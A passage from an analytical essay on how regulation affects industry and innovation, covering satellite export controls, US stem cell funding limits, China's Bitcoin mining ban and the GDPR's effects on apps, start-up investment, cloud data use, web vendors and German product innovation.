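The American share of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, is probably the fairest measure, because American companies had built most of the large low-orbit fleets launched in the late 1990s, and those fleets temporarily raised their share of the other two totals. By this measure, the American share fell by 10 percentage points rather than about 20.

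The timing also weakens the revenue figures as evidence of the rules' effect, because manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, usually two or three years after the order. American companies' share of revenue had already dropped from 63% to 52% by 1999–2001, when most of the satellites launched had been ordered before the rules changed. More than half of the total fall therefore came too early for the new rules to explain much of it.

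*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) argues that customers ordered many of the satellites launched in 1996–98 under the same arms rules that were blamed for ruining the industry after 1999. The government had controlled satellites under ITAR for most of the period since 1976 and had moved them to the Commerce Department only in 1996. Hoffner also blames the industry's decline on the collapse of the telecommunications boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. The State Department blamed foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites.

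By 2013, with ITAR still in force, American companies' share of revenue had risen to 69%, higher than before the change. Hoffner treats this as evidence that the rules did little lasting harm. But the revenue figures include satellites built for governments, so large American military orders could have raised the share even if no foreign customers had returned.

Individual orders are better evidence that the rules mattered. The Space Review reports that Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to the American rules after 1999 and placed more than six orders with European and Israeli suppliers. Arabsat, an operator owned by Arab governments, gave two satellites to the European company Astrium in 2003 instead of its usual American builder, mainly because it feared export approval delays. Telesat Canada also switched an order to Astrium. Congress had intended to keep American technology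 from China, not to drive away customers in friendly countries.

Estimates of the total loss vary widely. In the Air Force survey, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or $588 million a year. They blamed slow processing more than refusals, since the government denied fewer than 1% of licence applications. The Aerospace Industries Association, which was campaigning for looser rules, put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, more than three times the survey's annual figure. Companies can only guess which sales they would otherwise have won, and neither estimate has a control group.

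Few companies moved abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) drew on responses from 3,780 American organisations. Of these, 336 had avoided exporting products covered by ITAR and 128 said that export controls had helped create foreign competitors, but only 19 had relocated production or research facilities. A foreign manufacturer could gain customers without any American company moving a factory.

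Avoiding American parts was also harder than the advertising suggested. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, dropped its "ITAR-free" label after learning that American suppliers had misclassified parts since about 2000, SpaceNews reports. The State Department had retained some legal authority over the satellites all along, without the manufacturer or its customers knowing. In 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules but kept the ban on selling them to China.

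### Stem cell research after the 2001 funding limits

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers first isolated them in 1998. The process destroyed embryos, which made the research politically controversial. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding only for research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, but they had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded research.

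Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 founding articles on these cells. They compared this with research building on 51 articles about RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. Both fields grew out of American breakthroughs in 1998 and attracted intense interest, but the funding limits covered only stem cells. Laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields, so scientists leaving stem cell research were unlikely to inflate the comparison group.

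The researchers compared American with foreign output in stem cell research and RNA interference, before and after the change. They estimated that American stem cell output in 2002–03 was 59% below the level expected without the limits. If American and foreign scientists had published equally often in both fields before the change, and continued to do so in RNA interference, a 59% shortfall would mean that Americans published 41 stem cell papers for every 100 foreign ones. The estimated shortfall shrank to 29% for 2004–07, and by 2007 it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

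Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could replace federal money with donations. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors for it by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but showed no effect in later years, whereas papers by Americans alone fell much further. Furman and colleagues think that collaboration gave Americans access to laboratories in countries with looser rules. Americans could therefore do some of the work abroad without emigrating.

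American output was already an estimated 51% below the expected level in 2001, which is puzzling because the policy came in August and papers usually take at least six months to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute this early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze grant applications. If they are right, scientists responded as strongly to uncertainty about the policy as to the policy itself.

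The results also depend on the comparison group. When the comparison is with research on adult and animal stem cells, the American shortfall is significant only in 2002–03. Furman and colleagues consider that group unreliable because scientists could easily move into it from embryonic work, which would have changed its output too. All the estimates also compare Americans with foreigners, so they would overstate the American loss if the limits encouraged scientists in Britain, Israel or Singapore to do more. The evidence for a fall and recovery is convincing, but the exact percentages are less certain.

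### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that make vast numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. The first miner to solve it adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins. China hosted about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. The government then banned mining, and by June it was closing sites across the country.

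The Bitcoin network's total computing power fell to 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). By 21 December it had recovered to 194, almost its level before China's ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Analysts infer this total from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, so miners cannot inflate it by hiding their location. The figures therefore show that many machines stopped, and that within six months either those machines or new ones were running again.

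It is harder to establish where the miners went. The Cambridge Centre estimates each country's share from locations reported by mining pools (groups of miners who combine their computing power and divide the rewards). The June figure for China comes from *China can't seem to stop bitcoin mining* (2022), a blog post that repeats the Cambridge data.

| Share of world mining | June 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
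|---|---|---|---|
| China | 34.3% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 21.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | – | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | – | 11.2% | 4.7% |

A country's share of mining rises if miners elsewhere switch off, even when its own capacity stays the same. But American computing power also grew in absolute terms, from 26 exahashes per second in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since American capacity had already risen by two-thirds in the five months to June.

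The July and August figures, which show no Bitcoin mining in China, almost certainly overstate how much had left. China's reported share jumped to 22.3% in September, and nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre thinks many miners never stopped, but routed their connections through other countries until they felt safe. That would also explain why pools reported substantial mining in Germany and Ireland, where the Centre knew of almost none.

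Based on the shares and national totals, reported mining in China was about 41 exahashes per second in June 2021 and 40 in January 2022. June is a poor baseline because the crackdown had already begun, but the similar figures suggest that enforcement never came close to ending mining there. China's share stayed far below its April level, mainly because nearly all later growth was in other countries.

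The machines that did leave could move within months because mining depends little on where it is done. Unlike the linked chips that train a large AI model, each mining machine works independently. It is about the size of a shoebox and needs only cheap electricity, cooling and a modest internet connection. Miners have no local customers, and a coin sells for the same price wherever they produce it. Many Chinese operators already trucked their machines between provinces each year to use cheap hydropower in the rainy season. They also had reason to hurry, since newer models quickly make old machines unprofitable.

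Miners leaving China still needed buildings with enough power, which limited where they could go. American miners clustered in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, where the Cambridge Centre points to cheap electricity, available space and favourable laws. Kazakhstan took in many machines at first, but then suffered repeated power cuts, raised taxes on mining and began closing unregistered sites. Its Bitcoin computing power fell from 27 exahashes per second in October to 25 in January. The Centre also cites research suggesting that China's ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. Miners who left China gave up its hydropower, and many plugged their machines into grids that burned more coal and gas.

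## The GDPR and new apps, start-ups and investment, from 2018

The GDPR covers far more firms than the controls on encryption, satellites or Bitcoin mining did. It applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, meaning any information about a person, including the identifying numbers that websites assign to visitors. An organisation needs a legal basis for each use of the data, such as the person's consent or a contract that requires that use, and must state the purpose in advance. It must collect no more data than it needs, keep records to prove it complies and report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours. People can ask to see, correct, delete or transfer their data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

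The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016, and national regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018. Because it also covers foreign firms that serve EU residents, a developer could not escape it just by moving abroad. Johnson reports that by September 2022 a public tracker listed 1,279 fines totalling €2 billion. Most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

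### Why control groups are scarce

The law's wide reach also makes its effects hard to measure. Researchers could study American medical privacy laws by comparing states that adopted them early with states that adopted them late, but the GDPR took effect in every EU country at once. Firms outside Europe are an imperfect comparison group because many have European customers and others apply the GDPR's standards everywhere, an instance of the Brussels effect.

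The more a foreign firm resembles a European one, the more likely it is to sell in Europe and fall under the GDPR. A control firm with no link to Europe avoids this problem, but its business is less likely to have followed a parallel trend to European firms.

### The disappearance of a million apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) is the most widely cited study of the GDPR and innovation, but it had no control group. It tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps rose from 2.1 million to 2.8 million by the end of 2017, then fell by about a third within a year. In the quarter when the GDPR took effect, 600,000 apps disappeared, compared with about 100,000 per quarter before.

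Janßen and colleagues tried to find apps that the GDPR had not affected. Of the apps made by EU developers, 42% disappeared in the following year. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure ranged from 38% to 50%. They took this as a sign that the GDPR had affected apps worldwide, but a change in how Google ran its store could have produced the same pattern without the GDPR.

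*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) argues that most of the apps disappeared because Google was removing clones, outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Google Play lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store, also subject to the GDPR, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters afterwards, and it had lost nearly as many beforehand. Europe also provided less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so most developers had little reason to withdraw their apps worldwide because of a European rule.

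Janßen and colleagues found that the apps missing from the German version of the store had also gone from versions outside the EU. That looks more like a clean-up by Google than a withdrawal by developers, who could have left Europe alone. Some of their other evidence fits either explanation. Of the apps that asked for sensitive data, 30% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 16% of the rest, and the apps that disappeared had received fewer updates. Developers might have chosen not to spend money on making such apps comply, but Google also wanted to remove them.

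Kollnig and Binns' account has weaknesses too. One policy they cite, a minimum Android version, applied to new and updated apps from later in 2018, so it cannot easily explain removals that spring. Apple's store is also an imperfect comparison. Apple charged developers $99 a year, while Google charged $25 once, so many neglected apps had probably left Apple's store already.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019 and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs. The law therefore caused some of the exits, but the number can't be determined without Google's own records. The apps that disappeared accounted for about 3% of usage, so most users would hardly have noticed.

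### Fewer new apps

The fall in new apps is potentially more important, and Google's clean-up explains less of it. Janßen and colleagues discovered new apps through Google's suggestions of similar ones, so they often first saw an app months after its launch. To avoid mistaking this delay for a fall in launches, they compared the number of apps from each quarter that they had found within a fixed time after launch. By this measure, launches fell by 47.2% after the GDPR took effect. In separate data, launches on Apple's store also roughly halved, from about 200,000 a quarter.

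However, a worldwide slowdown in the app business could have reduced entry to both stores. The estimate compares launches before and after May 2018, so it attributes the entire change to the GDPR, much as Peltzman's equation attributed the whole shortfall in new medicines to the 1962 drug law. Entry began to fall before the GDPR took effect, which could mean that developers were preparing for the law or that the market was becoming saturated. Entry to Google Play continued to fall, to about 60,000 apps a quarter in 2020.

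In the German survey, one developer in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app because of the GDPR. The survey missed developers who had already left the business, and it could not count apps that nobody started. It is evidence that the GDPR kept some new apps off the market, but not that the law halved the number of new apps.

### From lost apps to lost welfare

How much users lose when fewer apps appear depends on whether developers can predict which ones will succeed. Suppose developers would launch 100 apps a year, of which ten would become popular, and a new rule stops 47 launches. If developers can spot the failures in advance, they drop the 47 least promising apps and users still get all ten popular ones. If developers have no idea which apps will succeed, users lose, on average, 4.7 of the ten popular apps.

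Janßen and colleagues found that developers had almost no idea in advance which apps would succeed. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number reaching 100,000 fell by 40.0%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Apps launched after the GDPR also accounted for 45.3% less usage per Android user than earlier apps had at the same age.

To estimate the loss to users, the researchers modelled how readily people switch between apps, then randomly removed 47.2% of the apps available in 2017. In the model, consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, fell by 32%. This is a long-run estimate, because it describes a market in which all the apps from before the GDPR have been replaced. It is also highly sensitive to the assumptions.

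| Assumptions | Fall in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 32% |
| A third fewer apps instead of 47.2% | About 20% |
| Developers can partly predict success | 17.5% |
| Apps are much closer substitutes for one another | About 13% |

The 17.5% estimate is probably better than the main one, because popular apps fell by slightly less than apps overall. The model matches that difference when the correlation between an app's expected and actual quality is only 0.12, which is still enough to nearly halve the loss. If the GDPR caused only part of the fall in entry, the loss is smaller still.

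These figures leave out the value of better privacy. Janßen and colleagues estimate that each user lost $28.74 a year in consumer surplus and gained between $1.13 and $11.25 from apps that asked for less sensitive data. But they have little confidence in the dollar value of the surplus, because they had no good way to measure how users respond to prices. They also calculate that if the true surplus was less than 28% of their estimate, the market had too many apps before the GDPR. At 28%, the loss would be about $8 a user, within their range for the privacy benefit.

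### Venture capital for European start-ups

Studies of venture capital do have a comparison group. In November 2018, months after the GDPR took effect, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) estimated that EU start-ups were getting 17.6% fewer weekly deals relative to American ones. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), extended the data to cover January 2014 to April 2019. It put the fall in monthly deals at 26.1%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for start-ups that relied heavily on data and 30% for those up to three years old.

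In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) then separated 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 by where the investors came from. Mario Leccese joined the original three researchers for this study.

| Deals in EU start-ups | Comparison group: deals in US start-ups | Estimated change in number of deals |
|---|---|---|
| Led by US investors | Led by EU investors | −20.6% |
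| Led by EU investors | Led by US investors | −13.0% |
| Only US investors | Only US investors | −19.3% |
| Only EU investors | Only EU investors | −8.8% |

American investors pulled back more than European ones, perhaps because an investor in California finds it harder than one in Paris to judge whether a Berlin start-up complies with European law. European investors probably pulled back too. Deals with only EU investors fell by 8.8%, which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13.0%, which the paper's introduction describes as not statistically significant, though its table of results marks it as significant at the weaker 10% level.

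Some American investors responded by letting a European investor take the lead. The number of EU deals they joined without leading rose by about 10%. The paper also reports a much larger rise in the probability that a deal included both American and European investors, given as 37% in one place and 37 percentage points in another. The percentage-point figure is too high, because the underlying regression coefficient implies a rise of at most about 8 points.

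The effect faded as investors got used to the law. There were up to 26% fewer EU deals involving American investors in the first ten months, but about 15% fewer at the end of 2019. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year. That is probably too high, because it is based on all the money in deals with at least one American investor, including what Europeans contributed.

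The Data Catalyst Institute, a data policy think tank, helped fund Wagman's work on the 2018 version and both Wagman's and Jia's work on the 2025 paper.

### Did the money go to American start-ups?

If American investors responded to the GDPR by backing companies in Boston instead of Berlin, comparing the two places would overstate Europe's loss.

Suppose American investors make 60 deals a month in Europe and 300 at home, and the GDPR leads them to switch 12 deals from Europe to home. European deals fall by 20% and American deals rise by 4%, so comparing the two gives a European fall of 23%. This error is small because the American market is so much larger. All 12 deals still take place, but in America, so leakage is complete. Concluding that the GDPR had destroyed a fifth of this investment would therefore be a bigger mistake.

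If American investors moved money from Europe to America, that would not directly affect the 20.6% estimate, because its comparison group is American deals led by Europeans. That estimate would be too high if European investors had also moved money to America, but NBER reports that their American deals fell after the GDPR took effect. A shift by American investors is more likely to distort the 19.3% estimate, which compares their European deals with their deals at home. Those home deals rose from about 200 a month in 2014 to about 350 after May 2018.

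INFORMS reports that the 2021 study's researchers found a similar fall when they compared the EU with the rest of the world excluding the United States. Money diverted to the United States could not have inflated that comparison, so such diversion probably explains little of the estimated fall in European deals. It is still unclear how much of the missing money investors put into start-ups elsewhere and how much they never spent.

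### Profits and small firms

Johnson concludes from the research up to 2022 that the GDPR raised firms' costs and lowered their revenue, and so reduced their profits, with small firms hurt most. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026) summarises several studies in which website visits, advertising revenue or online sales fell by roughly 5% to 15% relative to websites the law didn't cover. The falls in visits are probably overstated, because websites may have no record of visits by people who refuse to be tracked.

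Estimates of profits can also depend heavily on assumptions. In one version of Janßen and colleagues' model, which assumes that every app costs the same to develop, the GDPR reduces app developers' combined profits by 58%. In their main version, developers make no profit on average with or without the GDPR.

Under the GDPR, as under the 1962 drug law and Sarbanes-Oxley, fixed compliance costs burden small firms most. Small firms may also find it harder to get data. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a large telecoms company that asked its customers for consent again after the GDPR. The proportion who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let the company share their data with other firms. A new company with few customers may depend on data shared by other firms.

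*Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025) adds interviews with industry experts, who said that firms spend more on working out what the law requires than on the technology needed to comply. The interviews also suggest that some small firms avoid these costs by not complying, which gives them an advantage over larger competitors. Amazon paid for the study and has an interest in lighter rules, having received the largest GDPR fine issued up to September 2022.

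### The 2026 critical review

Martin and von Grafenstein expected the GDPR to have at most a modest effect on innovation. They concluded that the effect was significant and negative, even though they reject some of the best-known evidence for it. The German research ministry partly funded their work, and they declare no conflicts of interest.

The review questions the app study for the same reasons as Kollnig and Binns. Those objections are stronger for the apps that disappeared than for the ones that never launched, and the review does not discuss the fall in new apps on Apple's store.

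Martin and von Grafenstein also reject a study that found European firms storing 26% less data in the cloud than American firms by 2020, relative to earlier trends. The study assumed that the GDPR made storing data more expensive relative to computing with it, but the law regulates both. The largest fall was among manufacturers, which use less personal data than many service companies. They think the AI boom may be a better explanation, because it increased demand for cloud computing much faster in the United States. They are equally critical of a study claiming that clinical trials left Europe, partly because it did not allow for Covid.

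The AI boom could also have distorted the venture capital studies, though the review does not raise this. Jia and colleagues (2025) count AI companies among the start-ups that rely heavily on data, so an American AI boom would have made the gap between Europe and America especially large in that group. But a growing boom should have widened the gap through 2019, when the estimated effect was shrinking. The GDPR therefore remains the more likely cause of at least the initial fall.

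The rest of the case for a negative effect relies heavily on German surveys. In 2019, 14% of firms told the digital industry association Bitkom that the GDPR had caused innovation projects to fail or stopped them from starting. In later years, between 56% and 100% said so. ZEW, an economic research institute, got milder answers in 2019, when 35% of firms said the GDPR had complicated innovation, fewer than 5% said it had helped and 40% said it had made no difference. Bitkom represents companies that would benefit from lighter rules, and firms may find it convenient to blame a law for a failed project. Neither survey can show how valuable the lost projects were.

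Economists who analysed the ZEW data found no fall in total innovation up to 2020. Firms' sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Smaller and younger firms accounted for much of this shift. These changes are small, and Martin and von Grafenstein acknowledge that most measured effects are small. They worry that the harm could build up over time, but most of the data end around 2021.

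The GDPR also created a market for software that helps firms record consent, trace data and answer customers' requests, and several start-ups selling it reached valuations of over $1 billion. Most of the leading ones are American. Martin and von Grafenstein attribute this partly to the Brussels effect, which created demand for the software in North America, where start-ups could raise money and grow more easily.

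The two reviewers disagree about what to change. Martin, who studies innovation, wants fewer restrictions on collecting, using and sharing data. Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, thinks the text already allows much of what firms and researchers want to do, and blames uncertainty about its meaning and overcautious compliance, especially in Germany. Stern's finding that regulatory uncertainty delayed pioneering medical devices makes this explanation plausible. Six years after the GDPR took effect, nearly 80% of German companies had not fully implemented it, and a similar proportion called legal uncertainty a key challenge. But no study has yet separated the burden of the GDPR's restrictions from the burden of uncertainty about what they are.

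## How firms changed products and data use under the GDPR

Most firms covered by the GDPR stayed open and kept selling in Europe, but they had to change how they collected, stored and shared personal data, and some changed what they sold. Cloud bills and the traffic between websites and their suppliers record what firms did, whereas managers may exaggerate the changes in surveys.

### Less data in the cloud

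*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) uses one large cloud provider's records of how much storage and computing power each customer used. It covers about 16,000 firms that had used only European data centres before the GDPR and a similar number that had used only American ones. It compares each European firm with American firms in the same industry that had similar earlier use.

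In the second year after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored about 23% less data and did about 14% less computing, relative to the American trend. (These figures are converted from logarithmic estimates of -0.26 and -0.15.) Storage could have grown in both places but more slowly in Europe, so the relative fall doesn't mean that European firms deleted data. The results were similar for firms that used only one provider, so firms moving their data to a rival provider doesn't explain the fall.

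To work out what this cost the firms, Demirer and colleagues used a production function, an equation relating a firm's output to its inputs. In their version, firms combine data and computing to produce information, then combine information with labour, buildings and everything else. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative costs change:

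computing ÷ data = constant × (cost of data ÷ cost of computing)^elasticity

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between computing and data, based on changes in cloud prices before the GDPR, range from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software. At 0.4, a 10% rise in the relative cost of data leads a firm to use only about 4% more computing per gigabyte.

The researchers then inferred the hidden cost of holding data from how much computing firms used per gigabyte. If cloud prices stay the same but a firm starts using 8.3% more computing per gigabyte than its American counterparts, it is behaving as if data had become 22% more expensive. This assumes an elasticity of 0.4, since 1.22^0.4 is about 1.083. The average estimate for European firms was 22.4%. The hidden cost covers whatever grows with the amount of data a firm holds, such as security, deletion requests and the risk of a fine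 after a breach.

Total production costs rose far less than the cost of data. Data made up only 23% of what firms spent on data and computing, so their combined cost rose by an average of 3.9%. Data and computing are also a small part of most firms' costs.

| Industry | Rise in cost of data | Rise in cost of data and computing together | Their share of all costs | Rise in production costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
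| Software | 28.1% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.08% |

Across the three industries, the increase totals about €18 billion a year. The cost of data rose 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

These figures exclude multinational firms and fixed costs, such as employing a data protection officer. That may be why the effects seem mild compared with those in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, in which Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR reduced the profitability of companies targeting European consumers by raising their costs.

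The cost estimates also look too small to explain the size of the cuts. Manufacturers stored 40% less data and did 32% less computing. But Demirer and colleagues assume, based on earlier French research, that manufacturers barely substitute other inputs for information technology, so a 2.5% rise in the cost of data and computing should have reduced manufacturers' use of them by less than 1%. Either the GDPR imposed costs not included in the model, or something else caused much of the fall.

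If Martin and von Grafenstein are right that the GDPR burdens computing as well as storage, the true cost was higher than the model's estimate. That estimate is based on the ratio of computing to data, so it leaves out any cost that falls equally on both. This could explain why manufacturers, which cut both heavily, have the lowest estimated cost.

The other suggested explanation for the gap between European and American firms is an American AI boom, which would mean that the GDPR caused less of it. But the two groups had followed similar trends until the GDPR took effect. An AI boom would also probably have widened the gap in computing more than the gap in storage, but the storage gap widened more. The GDPR is therefore a likely cause of the shift away from data, but it is less certain how much of the total fall it explains.

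### Websites dropped outside vendors, then took them back

When someone opens a news site, the browser usually also contacts vendors that the site uses to sell advertising, count visitors or play videos. Many of these vendors recognise returning visitors with cookies, small files stored in the browser. Researchers can observe these contacts and identify a site's vendors without asking its owner.

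In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between late May and early December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. The average site had 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR took effect and 12.4 a week later. About three-quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

| | One week after the GDPR | 27 weeks after |
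|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Concentration rose because websites were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones, especially vendors owned by Google and Facebook. Large vendors may offer better products, or may seem safer to a site worried about its own liability. The increase seems to reflect the websites' choices rather than their visitors', because it did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent.

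Johnson and colleagues had no control group and only one scan from before the GDPR. This matters little for measuring a fall within a week, but more for judging the recovery, because the number of vendors per site had grown by about 6% in the previous year. If that growth would have continued without the GDPR, a site that had only returned to its old number by December was still about 3% below the number it would otherwise have had.

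Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tracked 110,706 websites over a longer period, from a year before the GDPR to six months after. They also found that the number of outside vendors fell at once, but it almost immediately returned to its earlier growth path. The number of vendors that set cookies stayed lower. Websites therefore seem to have resumed using outside services in general while still limiting some tracking of visitors.

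Less popular websites made larger cuts. Every vendor lost business at first, but Google lost relatively less, so its share of a smaller market grew. Neither study had data on vendors' prices, so it is unclear whether websites or advertisers paid more as a result.

### What weak enforcement contributed

A website that stopped using advertising vendors gave up income. Johnson and colleagues cite research that advertising prices fall by about half when advertisers cannot identify visitors through cookies. A site would accept that loss only if it expected a penalty for continuing to use the vendors, or thought its visitors cared about being tracked.

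Regulators were slow to impose penalties. They issued few fines in 2018, and 21 of 30 national data protection authorities later said they lacked the money, staff or technical resources they needed. The first GDPR-era fines over cookies came in December 2020, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. By then, websites had had two and a half years to set their own standards. Most consent notices made refusing much more work than accepting, and many sites contacted vendors before the visitor had answered.

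Weak enforcement probably helped the vendors return, since many sites may have concluded that nobody would punish them. Sites that added a consent tool took on more vendors, but this accounts for less than 2% of the rebound. The cuts lasted in advertising, the category that regulators criticised most.

The advertising figures have another possible explanation. Advertising vendors rely heavily on personal data, so keeping them would have been risky even if regulators had treated every category alike. Some sites may also have panicked and cut too much in May, then learned that the law allowed more than they had feared. The scans stopped two years before the French fines, so there is no way to tell from them whether real penalties reduced the number of vendors again.

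The cloud records provide only a weak test of whether stricter enforcement led firms to store less data. Demirer and colleagues compared countries whose regulators had a reputation for being strict with those whose regulators seemed lenient. Storage fell by about 6 percentage points more in the strict countries by the second year, but the difference was not statistically significant. The measure of strictness came from a 2008 survey of firms' impressions, so it may not reflect enforcement after 2018 well.

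### More improvements and fewer new inventions in Germany

Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, used German survey data covering 6,190 firms from 2011 to 2020 to examine whether the GDPR changed what firms sold. Martin and von Grafenstein rely on this analysis for part of their case.

All German firms that handle personal data have to obey the GDPR, so the researchers used the 2019 survey to find a control group. In that survey, firms said whether data protection law had helped or hindered their innovation. About 36% reported an effect, nearly always a harmful one. The researchers compared these firms with similar firms that reported none.

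Among the affected firms, the share of sales from incremental innovations, meaning products new to the firm but not to its market, rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from radical innovations, which were new to the market, fell by 0.9 points. New products make up a small part of most firms' sales, so these changes are proportionally large. From 2018 to 2020, incremental innovations provided 8.4% of the affected firms' sales and radical ones 2.0%. If the estimates are right, the shares without the GDPR would have been about 6.6% and 2.9%, so the law cut sales of radical innovations by almost a third. The change in combined sales of new products was not statistically significant.

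Firms less than 16 years old shifted most from radical to incremental innovation. Their share of sales from radical innovations fell by 3.0 percentage points, while the share from incremental ones rose by 3.2. Among firms over 30 years old, radical innovation did not fall.

Blind and colleagues think the GDPR led firms to reorganise in useful ways. To comply, firms had to find out what data they held and how it moved between departments, and in doing so they noticed ways to improve existing products. The work left less time and money for anything entirely new. In a 2020 survey of German technology and knowledge-intensive service firms, 36% said that reviewing their systems for the GDPR had improved their IT routines.

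Firms may instead have counted compliance work as innovation. A software company that updated its payroll program to handle deletion requests could report the update as a product new to the firm, even if its competitors had made the same update. Blind and colleagues acknowledge that many of the innovations may have been tools to help customers comply, and that other firms may have added privacy features that already existed elsewhere.

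The differences between industries favour this second explanation. Incremental innovation rose by 3.0 points in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points in those that sell mainly to consumers. Firms with many consumers hold a lot of personal data to reorganise, but firms that sell to businesses have customers who need help with compliance. Blind and colleagues suggest instead that consumer firms already reviewed their data regularly and so had less left to discover. The survey did not collect data on what the new products were, so it cannot settle the question. Compliance products can be valuable to their buyers, but they are weak evidence that regulation makes firms more inventive.

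The finding that radical innovation fell has its own weakness, because firms in effect chose their own group by saying whether data protection law had hindered them. A firm that had just abandoned an ambitious product had a reason to blame the law, whether or not it was the cause. Similar trends in the two groups before 2018 do not rule out this problem, because the firms answered the question afterwards. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the details of the analysis. For firms that felt hindered, ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms* reports a rise of 0.9 points and a fall of 0.6, compared with 1.6 and 1.2 in the published article.

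### AI inventions that need less data

Blind and colleagues suspect that the GDPR held back radical innovation partly by making personal data harder to use in AI. Patent applications give some idea of how inventors responded. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 by how much data their methods needed. Methods that generate synthetic data, for example, can reduce the need to collect real records.

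After the GDPR, patent applicants with more business in the EU filed more patents on data-saving methods and fewer on data-intensive ones, even though inventors worldwide were moving towards methods that needed more data. Firms based in the EU accounted for most of the shift. The GDPR also appears to have reduced the total number of AI patents in the EU and strengthened the position of established companies.

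The shift toward data-saving methods is a form of redesign, and it could be useful if those methods work well. But the fall in total patenting suggests that the new inventions did not fully replace the lost ones. Patents are also an incomplete measure, because companies keep many AI methods secret or publish them without a patent, and few patents become successful products.

*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a student thesis, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no statistically significant effect on the number of AI patents or the choice of methods. A comparison of only five countries could easily miss a moderate effect, and Canadian and Israeli firms that sell in Europe are also subject to the GDPR. Frey and colleagues' comparison of applicants by their exposure to the EU is better suited to the question, but the thesis is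 a reason not to treat their result as settled.

### One version for the world, or a separate one for Europe

Some websites changed their practices for visitors whom the GDPR did not protect. Peukert and colleagues found that even websites based outside the EU with non-EU audiences reduced their use of outside vendors in May 2018. They call this a sign of the Brussels effect.

The GDPR's effect was weaker and shorter on websites with no apparent link to the EU than on European ones. Websites based in the EU with European audiences had an average of 6.96 vendors that set cookies in the year before the GDPR and 6.53 in the six months after, a fall of 6%. For websites with no apparent link to the EU, the average fell by 2%, from 6.54 to 6.42. The total number of vendors on these sites also recovered faster than on European ones.

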